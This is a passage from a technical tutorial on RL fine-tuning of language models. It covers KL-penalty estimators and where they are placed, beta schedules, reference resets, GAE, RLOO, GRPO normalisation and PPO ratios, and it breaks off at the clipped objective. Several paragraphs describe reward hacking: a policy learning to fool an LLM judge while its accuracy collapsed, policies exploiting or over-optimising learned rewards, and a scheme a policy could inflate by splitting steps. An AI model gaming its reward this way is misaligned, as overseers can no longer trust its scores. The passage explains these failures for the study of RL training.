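k3 in the loss does pull towards the reference model, but β then means something else. Suppose two one-token responses are equally probable under the reference model and score 1 and 0. At β = 0.1, the correct penalty has its optimum at odds of 22,000 to 1. For the swapped divergence, Tang and Munos give the optimum as

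π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Here λ is about 1.05, and the odds are only 20 to 1. The swapped divergence grows without limit as the policy drives any response's probability to zero, so it protects low-scoring responses much more strongly. A value of β from a run with k1 in the reward is therefore no guide for a run with k3 in the loss.

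### Later tokens and older weights

A penalty in the loss also leaves out an early token's effect on which tokens follow, and so on how far the rest of the response departs from the reference model. The full gradient weights each token by the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones. For response A, whose log-ratios are 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0, the weights are 3.0, 1.5 and 1.0. With k2 in the loss, each token is weighted only by its own log-ratio, so the weights are 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0. With k1 in the reward, a program that credits each token with its own reward and all later ones gets the full weights.

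The derivation also assumes that the responses came from the current policy. After the first optimizer step on a batch, they come from an older one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, show that GRPO's penalty then lacks a factor, the importance ratio w = π_θ/π_old, and propose using w · k3 in the loss. This helps even on the first step, when w equals 1, because w still has a gradient:

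∇(w · k3) = w · ( ∇k3 + k3 · ∇log π_θ )

The right-hand side contains both terms of the correct gradient, at least for each token on its own. In a mathematics run with an answer key, one of the methods that correct the penalty reached a best accuracy of 52% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 47% for the method from *DAPO* and 41% for GRPO. It also used different clipping and updated the reference model during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the penalty.

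### What the placements do in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and scored the responses against an answer key. Each update used fresh samples, with five responses per prompt, a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The reference was the starting model, and β was 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

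| Placement | Gradient, for the whole response | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Wrong | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. For Qwen, the paper's text lists 0.05 and 0.1 as the stable values, but the graph's caption says that training was unstable at 0.1 and 1, so it is clear only that Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1. In the stable runs, Qwen performed about as well as with no penalty, as expected when the penalty's average gradient is zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise caused the failures. Llama's failure at 0.05 but not at 0.1 also looks more like chance than a threshold.

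They then compared the two stable placements after 250 steps, averaging over three seeds and 32 responses per question. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by these relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

These gains are relative, so a 19.1% gain would raise a score of 50 to about 60. A shorter run with Qwen at β = 0.1 added each estimator to both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct. Both versions scored higher than k3 in the loss alone. The best mathematics score came from k1 in the reward alone, and the best score on the science questions came from k3 in both.

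Tang and Munos found no such gap. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same problems, and at β = 0.001 the correct gradient and k3 in the loss reached similar rewards for the same amount of KL. The two methods differed only when the models were far apart. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence alone, k3 in the loss reduced the divergence little, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily. Accounting for later tokens reduced the divergence even faster.

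The two studies may disagree because they hold different things constant. Tang and Munos compare runs at equal KL, while Shah and colleagues compare them at equal β, where k3 in the loss is probably the tighter constraint. In Shah and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell as β rose under both placements, so a tighter constraint alone could account for part of the gap. The swapped divergence also stayed lower with k3 in the loss, which is consistent with this, although they don't regard it as an explanation. A sweep with much smaller values of β for k3 in the loss would settle the question.

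The penalty was more useful when the samples were old. In asynchronous training, generation continues while the policy updates, so responses come from weights that are several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with β = 0.005. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics at level 10, where k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss on every evaluation. These results make k1 in the reward the better default for both fresh and old samples, although the theory doesn't predict them, because no placement has a correct gradient in asynchronous training.

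In verl, a widely used training program, the settings for k1 in the reward are `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`. The study did not include k2. It also scored responses only against answer keys, so for learned rewards, the case for k1 in the reward rests on the mathematics and on its long use in RLHF, including in InstructGPT.

### A fixed or adaptive β

With a learned reward, β can be too low or too high. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that people rated the InstructGPT models poorly when β was 0 or 2, and that the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02. Those values depend on the scale of that reward model's scores, so a new run needs its own small sweep, judged by people or an independent grader.

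A fixed β doesn't fix the distance. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 8 nats, the measured divergence is 10 and β is 0.1. The relative error is 0.25, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises to 0.102. No single batch can change β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 batches.

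This slowness prevents β from reacting to noise, but it also lets the policy overshoot. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward fell partway through a PPO run with an adaptive β that started at 0.05. The policy had moved so far that the penalty dominated the reward. The paper promotes a competing algorithm, but any slow controller could plausibly fail this way. A fixed target is also stricter for longer responses. A target of 8 nats allows 0.15 nats per token in a 53-token summary and 0.002 in a 4,000-token solution, so if responses grow during training, the controller tightens the penalty on every token.

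A fixed β is easier to interpret and better for most runs. The controller is most useful in experiments that compare methods, where equal distance from the reference model makes the comparison fair.

### Resetting the reference model

In a long run with a fixed reference model, the penalty grows as the policy improves. *Scaling Up RL* reports that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and the updates shrank. The remedy was to periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer's running averages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey, says the stall begins after a few hundred steps.

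A reset sets every log-ratio to zero, so the policy can move the same distance again at no initial cost. If training reached the optimum each time, the result after n stages would be

π_n(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( n · r(x, y) / β )

This is the optimum for a single run with β/n. Ten stages at β = 0.1 therefore permit as much drift as one run at β = 0.01. Resets add control over the pace, since each stage limits how far the policy moves before the next begins.

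*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) argues that, with a fixed reference, a penalty weak enough to allow large improvements doesn't stop the policy from losing good responses that the starting model could produce, while a strong penalty limits the improvement. It argues that if the reference is reset periodically, the policy can keep those responses and still approach the optimum, provided that training solves each stage accurately enough. Zhang and colleagues also update the reference, either after a set number of steps or when the average KL passes a threshold, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference.

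Resetting the reference also risks letting the policy drift far from the original model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes runs in which the reward rises steadily, KL climbs without limit, and results on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It advises keeping β at 0.001 or more and leaving the reference fixed, unless the algorithm is designed for a moving one. If the policy is already exploiting the reward, a reset makes the exploit part of the new reference, and the penalty then discourages the policy from unlearning it.

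That danger should be greatest with a learned reward, but resets improved results in the available experiment, which used the Reddit summarisation task. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports this result, and also that resets led the policy to regions where small changes in the weights barely affect the reward and where the reward model was more accurate. One summarisation task is weak evidence for resetting the reference in other runs against a reward model. Whatever the reward, a run with resets should keep logging the divergence from the original model, because the divergence from the current reference drops to zero at each reset.

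### Running without a penalty

Many recent runs on mathematics and code omit the penalty. *DAPO* does, and Ackermann and colleagues list the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as other recent examples. Without the penalty, these runs don't need to keep a reference model in memory or run it on each response. The policy can also move as far from the starting model as the task requires, which matters when it has to learn long chains of thought that the starting model rarely writes. These runs still limit each update in other ways, such as clipping.

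The results with fresh samples and an answer key mostly support this choice. In the range Shah and colleagues tested, raising β lowered accuracy on both mathematics and the science questions, so a stronger penalty showed no sign of protecting abilities outside the training task. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run without a penalty did best. But their values of β were high. At β = 1, even the optimal policy would raise a 50% success rate only to 73%, so these runs are poor evidence against using a β of 0.001 or less.

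*Scaling Up RL* argues that a small penalty helps in long runs because it sustains entropy, stabilises training and reduces overfitting to misleading rewards. That run began from a model that could already reason, so drifting could do more harm than in a run that starts from a raw pretrained model. The asynchronous runs by Shah and colleagues are another reason to keep a small penalty. Cheng and colleagues found that whether the penalty helps can also depend on the difficulty of the prompts.

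In some experiments the penalty limits the size of each update rather than anchoring the policy to a starting model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, with no reference model, and measured the divergence from the weights that had generated the batch. Its GRPO baseline learned from rewards that came only at the end of a sequence when β was 0.04, but errors increased during training when β was 0. The penalty was compensating for several passes over the same data, so the result is weak evidence about whether a run needs a frozen reference.

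For learned rewards, the evidence favours keeping some restraint on the policy. InstructGPT did poorly without a KL penalty (β = 0), and Huang and colleagues' summarisation policies over-optimised the reward even with one. The same caution applies when a language model grades the answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answer. The policy still learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy collapsed as the gradient norm rose sharply.

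Instead of using a KL penalty, they penalise the squared length of the gradient, which steers the policy away from narrow peaks in the reward. This requires computing a second gradient at slightly shifted weights. They report better results than with a KL penalty, whether the reward comes from a reward model, an answer key or a judge. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions instead of tokens, and it doesn't cover errors spread over a broad region of responses, such as a general preference for length. Until others have reproduced the results, the KL penalty is the safer choice with a reward model. With a reliable answer key and fresh samples, β = 0 is a reasonable starting point, and a small penalty is worth adding if training becomes unstable or held-out results fall.

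### The penalised rewards in the example

The worked example uses k1 in the reward with β = 0.1 and adds the score to the last token's reward, which is the usual arrangement according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

| Response | Score | k1 | Reward on token 1 | Reward on token 2 | Reward on token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.0 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 1.90 | 1.7 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
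| C | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.1 |
| D | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.1 |

C gets a small bonus because the policy now assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does. The ranking stays the same, but A's lead over B shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8 because the policy has moved further from the reference model on A than on B. With k3 in the loss, the rewards would remain at 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 and −1.0, and the penalty would apply only when the program updates the weights.

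## Turning rewards into advantages

A response gets its score at the last token, although every earlier token helped or hurt. Working out how much each token contributed is the credit assignment problem. Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem is correct until a wrong sign halfway through leads to a wrong answer. Ideally, the update would make the wrong sign less probable and leave the probabilities of the earlier steps unchanged, but the score doesn't show where the error was.

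A program can train a value model to predict the reward at each token, which gives each token its own advantage. It can also compare whole responses to the same prompt and give every token in a response the same advantage. With this second method, if a solution fails because of a wrong sign, its sound steps are penalised too. The method relies on averaging over many responses to offset this, since the sound steps also appear in correct solutions, where they are rewarded, while the wrong sign appears mostly in failed ones.

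### Generalised advantage estimation

Write s_t for the prompt together with the tokens before token t, and V(s_t) for the value model's prediction of the reward still to come. Once the policy has chosen token t, the program has that token's reward r_t and a new prediction, V(s_{t+1}). The change in expected reward is

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

with V set to 0 after the last token. If the value model were perfect, δ_t would be the token's true advantage. For a reward of 1 or 0, a wrong sign that cuts the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 5% would get −0.55, and a step that left the chance unchanged would get 0.

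Real value models make errors, so generalised advantage estimation (GAE) also counts the changes at later tokens, with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

The program works backwards from the last token, because A_t = δ_t + γλ · A_{t+1}. For response A in the worked example, with β = 0.1, γ = 1 and invented predictions of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2, the results are:

| Token | Reward | Value before the token | δ | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
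|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.114 | 1.20 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.015 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At λ = 0.95, token 2 gets 0.35 + 0.95 · 0.70 = 1.015, and token 1 gets 0.15 + 0.95 · 1.015 = 1.114.

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Lambert explains that RLHF runs set it to 1 because they optimise the whole response rather than individual tokens. With γ at 0.99, the first token of a 500-token response would get less than 1% of the score.

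### What λ trades

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the sum of the rewards from token t onwards minus V(s_t). The value model then serves only as a baseline, so its errors don't bias the gradient, but the advantage is noisy because it depends on every later sampled token. At λ = 0, the advantage depends on one reward and two predictions. This removes most of the noise but lets the value model's errors bias the gradient.

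Suppose the value model predicts 2.0 instead of 0.8 after the first token of response A. The advantage of token 2 falls by 1.2 at every λ, to −0.185 at λ = 0.95, so the update lowers that token's probability even though response A is the best of the four. On average, the error doesn't change the update at that position, because it lowers the advantage of every token the policy might have chosen there by the same amount.

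The effect on token 1 is more harmful. Its advantage rises by (1 − λ) · 1.2, which is 0 at λ = 1, 0.06 at λ = 0.95 and 1.2 at λ = 0. More samples don't remove this error, because the inflated prediction depends on which first token the policy chose. The policy therefore learns to choose tokens that lead to text the value model overrates.

λ also sets how far the final score reaches directly. With γ = 1, a reward that arrives n tokens later has weight λ^n. At λ = 0.95, this weight halves about every 14 tokens. In a 53-token summary, the first token gets 7% of the final score directly, and the value model's predictions have to supply the rest. In a 4,000-token solution, the direct share is practically zero. Keeping it at 7% over that distance would take a λ of about 0.9993. The common setting of 0.95 is therefore a poor default for long reasoning responses, and λ = 1 is a safer starting point.

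In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 by training Llama-7B with PPO and a learned reward model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue dataset. The reward fell steadily as λ fell from 1 to 0. They argue that a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each position, so there is less noise to remove than in other uses of reinforcement learning, and removing it isn't worth the added bias. The responses in these runs were short, so the value model had a better chance of relating early tokens to the final score than it would in a long solution.

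### Training the value model

The value model learns by regression. For each token, the program adds the advantage to the old prediction and uses the sum as a fixed target:

target_t = A_t + V_old(s_t)

The value model's loss is the squared difference between its current prediction and this target. For response A at λ = 0.95, the targets are 1.614, 1.815 and 1.90. At λ = 1, they are the sums of the rewards that followed, 1.70, 1.85 and 1.90. When λ is below 1, the targets depend partly on the value model's own predictions, so an error in those predictions can persist for many batches. The rewards include the KL penalty, so adjusting β during training also changes the targets.

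Many programs also clip the value loss. With a limit of 0.2, the loss on the current batch can push a prediction of 0.5 towards a target of 1.614 only until it reaches 0.7. The program uses the larger of the clipped and unclipped losses, and beyond 0.7 that is the clipped loss, whose gradient is zero. The limit is in reward units, so 0.2 is much stricter for a reward model whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.9 than for an answer key that gives 1 or 0.

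The value model's starting weights matter because the policy learns from its predictions right away. Huang and colleagues copied the reward model's weights, as in OpenAI's original work, and report that this can greatly improve the first gradients. A reward model already produces numbers on the right scale, but it was trained only on its output at the EOS token. For the summary whose token values appear in the scoring section, a fresh copy would predict a reward of −3.93 just before "alone", although the summary scored 0.65. Ignoring the KL penalty, GAE at λ = 0.95 would give "alone" an advantage of 4.44, the question mark 2.46 and the EOS token 0.41. These advantages reflect the value model's errors at each position much more than the quality of the words chosen.

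This phase is probably a short part of the complete run, since raising a prediction from −7 to 0.65 in steps of 0.2 takes about 40 of the nearly 2,000 batches. Huang and colleagues found that the trained value model acted like a reward model for every token, predicting the final outcome as the response unfolds.

Lambert's *Lecture 4* lists starting the value model from the supervised model, with a new output layer, as an option that needs fewer resources but makes early training unstable. Runs that score responses against an answer key often have to start this way because they have no reward model to copy. Many programs therefore train the value model on scored responses for a while before updating the policy. Whether this warm-up was long enough can be checked by comparing the variance of the prediction errors with the variance of the observed rewards-to-go, on responses the value model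 hasn't trained on. If the errors vary as much as the rewards-to-go, the value model predicts no better than a constant and isn't ready to be used for policy updates.

The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 14 GB in 16-bit precision, so the four models in a PPO run need about 56 GB before gradients and optimizer state. Some programs save memory by adding a value output to the policy network, but this risks interference between the policy and the value function, which is why Stiennon and colleagues kept them separate.

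### The leave-one-out baseline

The simplest baseline that doesn't need a value model is a moving average of all rewards so far. It takes no extra memory but ignores differences between prompts, so training may make even the worst response to an easy prompt more likely.

With several responses to each prompt, the program can use the others as the baseline. This method is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), after REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. For response i in a group of G:

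A_i = R_i − (1/(G − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} R_j

R_i is the response's total reward after the KL penalty, and every token in the response gets the same A_i. In the worked example, the other three responses average −0.033 for A, so its advantage is 1.7 + 0.033 = 1.733:

| Response | Penalised reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | Reward minus the mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | −0.033 | 1.733 | 1.3 |
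| B | 0.9 | 0.233 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| D | −1.1 | 0.9 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

A baseline must not depend on the response it applies to, and RLOO meets this condition by leaving out the response's own reward. Subtracting the mean of the whole group breaks the condition but only scales the advantages. Each entry in the last column is the RLOO advantage times (G − 1)/G, or 0.75 here, so the update keeps its direction and shrinks by a quarter, which a higher learning rate can offset. The factor matters when some prompts get more responses than others, because subtracting the group mean then gives prompts with fewer responses less weight, which RLOO does not do.

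A small group makes a noisy baseline. If the rewards for a prompt have variance σ², the RLOO advantages for a group of G responses have variance σ² · G/(G − 1), compared with σ² if the baseline were the true average. The excess is 100% at G = 2, 33% at G = 4 and 7% at G = 16. Estimating the average more accurately therefore helps little beyond about 16 responses, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that large groups help for other reasons.

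### Group normalisation in GRPO

GRPO also subtracts the group mean, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r is the raw score, because GRPO keeps the KL penalty in the loss. The scores in the worked example are 2, 1, 0 and −1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The advantages are 1.342 for A, 0.447 for B, −0.447 for C and −1.342 for D.

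These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by G. The sample version divides by G − 1 and gives 1.162 and 0.387 instead of 1.342 and 0.447. Lambert writes the formula with G, but his example code calls PyTorch's standard-deviation function, which divides by G − 1 by default. Dividing by G − 1 makes the advantages 13% smaller at G = 4 and less than 1% smaller at G = 64, so the difference matters only when comparing small-group runs from different programs.

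*DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives three arguments for dropping the value model. The value model takes about as much memory and computation as the policy. It is also hard to train accurately at every token when only the last token has a score. Finally, reward models are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question, which suits a method that compares such answers. The paper's main run used a learned reward model, though that model's training labels came from checking the answers. The run sampled 64 responses of up to 1,024 tokens to each question, drawing questions from a pool of about 144,000.

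The paper also describes a version with finer credit assignment, in which a second kind of reward model scores every reasoning step. The program normalises all the step scores in the group together, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Suppose one response has step scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and another has 0.6 and 0.8. The normalised scores are 0.82 and −1.63 for the first response, and 0 and 0.82 for the second. In the first response, tokens in the bad second step get an advantage of −1.63. Tokens in the good first step get −0.82, which is half as large but still negative because the sum includes the bad step. The sum also grows with the number of steps, so a policy could raise its advantages by splitting good work into more steps.

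### Which prompts gain weight

Dividing by each group's own standard deviation changes how much different prompts contribute. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the effect for right-or-wrong scores. If k of G responses are right, the mean score is μ = k/G and the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Each right response gets an advantage of (1 − μ)/σ, and each wrong one gets −μ/σ. Let u be the average gradient of the log-probability over the right responses and v the average over the wrong ones. The group's contribution is then

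(1/G) · [ k · ((1 − μ)/σ) · u − (G − k) · (μ/σ) · v ] = σ · (u − v)

because k(1 − μ)/G and (G − k)μ/G both equal σ². Without the division, the contribution is σ² · (u − v). For G = 16, with u − v the same length for every prompt, the contributions relative to an evenly split group are:

| Right responses out of 16 | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 or 12 | 87% | 75% |
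| 2 or 14 | 66% | 44% |
| 1 or 15 | 48% | 23% |

The division therefore about doubles the relative weight of a prompt that the policy solved or failed only once in 16 attempts. Evenly split groups contribute the most with or without the division.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias and propose removing the division. Their method, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the group mean. They point out that the standard deviation doesn't appear in the derivation of the policy gradient. With the division, the program no longer maximises the average success rate p. In the limit of very large groups, it maximises the average of 2 · arcsin(√p), where a gain of one percentage point counts 2.3 times as much at a success rate of 5% or 95% as at 50%.

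Small groups weaken this effect considerably, because most groups on a very hard prompt contain no right answer and contribute nothing. When G is 8, Bay and Yearick's formula for the expected update implies that a prompt with a 5% success rate contributes 25% as much as one with a 50% rate if advantages are divided by the standard deviation, and 19% as much if they aren't. With very large groups, the figures are 44% and 19%. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes little difference in a run with 8 responses per prompt but a large difference in one with several hundred.

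The main argument for keeping the division is that the prompts it favours may be the valuable ones. Lambert notes that a prompt with only a few right answers can be among the hardest the policy is able to learn from, and that Dr. GRPO gives it less weight. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. But each of the 6,000 simulated prompts had its own parameter, so progress on one could not interfere with progress on another, whereas in a language model it can. The division also favours nearly solved and nearly impossible prompts equally. Bay and Yearick estimate that, on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, it raises the share of the gradient that goes to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. Selecting hard problems directly can concentrate training on them without also giving more weight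 to easy ones.

The language-model evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with an answer key. The model improved with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, but with GRPO its responses kept getting longer after reward growth had slowed, and with Dr. GRPO its wrong answers were much shorter. But Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division of the loss by response length, and that change fits the results better than removing the division by the standard deviation. A clean test would change only the division by the standard deviation and report accuracy separately for hard, medium and easy problems.

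### Groups with nearly equal scores

With a learned reward model, the division has a more serious drawback. Suppose a batch contains the group from the worked example and another group whose four responses are almost equally good:

| | Clear differences | Near tie |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 1.03, 1.01, 0.99, 0.97 |
| Minus the group mean | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 0.03, 0.01, −0.01, −0.03 |
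| Divided by the group's standard deviation | 1.342, 0.447, −0.447, −1.342 | 1.342, 0.447, −0.447, −1.342 |
| Divided by the batch's standard deviation | 1.897, 0.632, −0.632, −1.897 | 0.038, 0.013, −0.013, −0.038 |

GRPO gives both groups the same advantages. But in the first group, the best response scores 3 higher than the worst, which implies a predicted 95% chance that a person prefers it. In the second group, the gap is 0.06 and the predicted chance is 51.5%. The reward models in the summarisation reproduction matched people's preferences on at most 69% of comparisons, so a ranking based on gaps of a few hundredths is close to random.

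Near ties become more common as training makes the policy's responses more alike. GRPO's squared advantages in a group add up to G however small the reward gaps are, so nearly tied groups still update the weights at full strength. With an answer key, the smallest nonzero spread occurs when one response is graded differently from the rest, and that difference is usually real information. Dividing by each group's standard deviation is therefore much harder to justify with a reward model.

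Programs usually add a small constant, such as 0.0001, to the standard deviation, but a constant this small only prevents division by zero. A constant of 0.5 would shrink the largest advantage to 0.06 in the near tie and to 0.93 in the other group. The right constant depends on how much a reward model's scores vary between equally good responses. Rescoring paraphrases or comparing reward models trained from different seeds can provide an estimate of this variation.

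A KL penalty inside the reward causes a similar problem. Suppose an answer key marks all four responses in the worked example correct. Their rewards then differ only in the KL penalty, which is β times their log-ratios of 3, 1, −1 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels β and gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0, so a penalty meant to be tiny determines the whole update for that prompt. Runs that put the KL penalty in the reward can avoid this by using RLOO or another method that doesn't divide by the group's spread, or by skipping groups whose raw scores are equal.

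### Whitening over the whole batch

Many programs instead whiten advantages over the whole batch, subtracting the mean of all response tokens' advantages and dividing by their standard deviation. PPO programs have long done this, and Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually normalises over the batch. REINFORCE++, a method without a value model, also relies on it. All prompts in the batch then share one divisor, so a group with small gaps between its rewards keeps its small advantages, as the last row of the table shows.

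Whitening keeps the update size steady when the spread of rewards changes between batches, but it scales noise and real differences alike. If the responses to every prompt earn nearly equal rewards late in a run, the batch's standard deviation shrinks and whitening amplifies the noise for every prompt. Logging the standard deviation before dividing by it shows when this happens.

At λ = 1, subtracting the mean also corrects a value model whose predictions are all too high or too low by the same amount. If they are one point too low, all advantages are one point too high, and whitening removes the excess. At λ = 0.95, the correction is only partial because the excess varies by token. It is still one point at the last token but only 0.07 at the first token of a 53-token response, so subtracting the same mean from every advantage leaves the last ones too high and the first ones too low. Whitening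 also doesn't remove prediction errors that differ by position, such as those from an untrained copy of the reward model.

In a large batch, the subtracted mean is nearly a constant and acts like any other baseline, so it doesn't change the expected gradient. This differs from reward whitening, where adding a constant to every token's reward favours or penalises longer responses. In a very small batch, subtracting the mean can turn a positive advantage negative. If response A were the only one in the batch, its advantages of 1.114, 1.015 and 0.70 would become 0.97, 0.41 and −1.38, and the update would lower the probability of its final token. Whitening should therefore cover the whole collected batch, not just the few responses that fit on one GPU at a time.

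### How the methods compare

Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods using learned reward models on two tasks, the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. They used Pythia-6.9B for both tasks and also Llama-7B for dialogue. GPT-4 judged the results against reference summaries for the Reddit posts and against the human-preferred replies for dialogue. The table gives the percentage of wins:

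| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | Other responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | Other responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | Moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Value model, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Value model, GAE | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

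RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but much of this gap has little to do with the value model. Vanilla policy gradient, which also uses a value model but drops PPO's clipping and fixes λ at 1, beat PPO by 20 points on dialogue with Llama. PPO's replies there averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that this PPO run went wrong. Results elsewhere also suggest that PPO can do better than it did here. Huang and colleagues' best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO policy won nearly 80% of comparisons on the same summarisation task, although against different rival summaries and with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

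The comparison between the vanilla policy gradient and REINFORCE is more informative about value models. The vanilla policy gradient, which uses a learned prediction at every token, did no better than REINFORCE, which uses one moving average for all prompts, and it did slightly worse on dialogue. The two methods also treat partial responses differently, but a useful value model should still have produced a visible gain. RLOO's lead over REINFORCE is better evidence for a prompt-specific baseline, though the extra responses per prompt may explain some of that lead. Increasing the number of responses from two to four improved two of the three results and worsened the third.

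For a run with a reward model and responses of up to a few hundred tokens, these results favour RLOO, with whitening over the batch if the size of the updates varies too much. RLOO needs one model fewer than PPO and has no λ, value targets or warm-up to misconfigure. All the win rates come from a language model acting as judge, and Ahmadian and colleagues didn't study over-optimisation, so each run still needs checking against human preferences.

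Their results are a weaker guide to long reasoning responses. A group baseline gives every token of a failed 4,000-token solution the same negative advantage, including thousands that were sound, so a value model has more room to improve on it. But predicting the outcome from the middle of a long solution is also harder, and at λ = 0.95 the advantages of early tokens depend almost entirely on those predictions. Liu and colleagues mention two open projects from 2025, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, that used PPO to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning training. A value model can therefore work in such runs, but their success doesn't show that it contributed to the result.

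A direct test would compare two training runs with equal compute, one using a group baseline and the other a value model at λ = 1. It would also measure how much better the value model predicts the final score than the group's average does, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a response. If the value model predicts no better than the average until the last few hundred tokens, it uses extra compute without improving credit assignment at the point where the solution went wrong.

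## Updating the policy

The program now has an advantage for every response token. Because generating responses takes most of the running time, many programs take several optimizer steps along the policy gradient before discarding a batch, rather than just one. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses, so the update has to correct for that difference and limit how far the policy moves.

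### The importance ratio and the clipped objective

The correction is the importance ratio, which compares a token's probability under the current policy and the old policy:

w = π_θ / π_old = exp( log π_θ − log π_old )

If a token's log-probability has risen by 0.3, its ratio w is e^0.3 ≈ 1.35. The current policy is 1.35 times as likely to choose the token as the old policy was, so the program multiplies the token's advantage A by 1.35. The gradient of w · A is w · A · ∇log π_θ, which is the ordinary policy gradient when w is 1.

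An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a response. For 1,000 tokens with ratios of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and a few such responses would dominate the update. Most programs therefore weight each token by its own ratio, an approximation that is accurate only while the two policies are close.

Repeated steps on w · A would keep pushing the ratios further from 1. PPO removes the incentive to do so. Its objective, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is the average over tokens of

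min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

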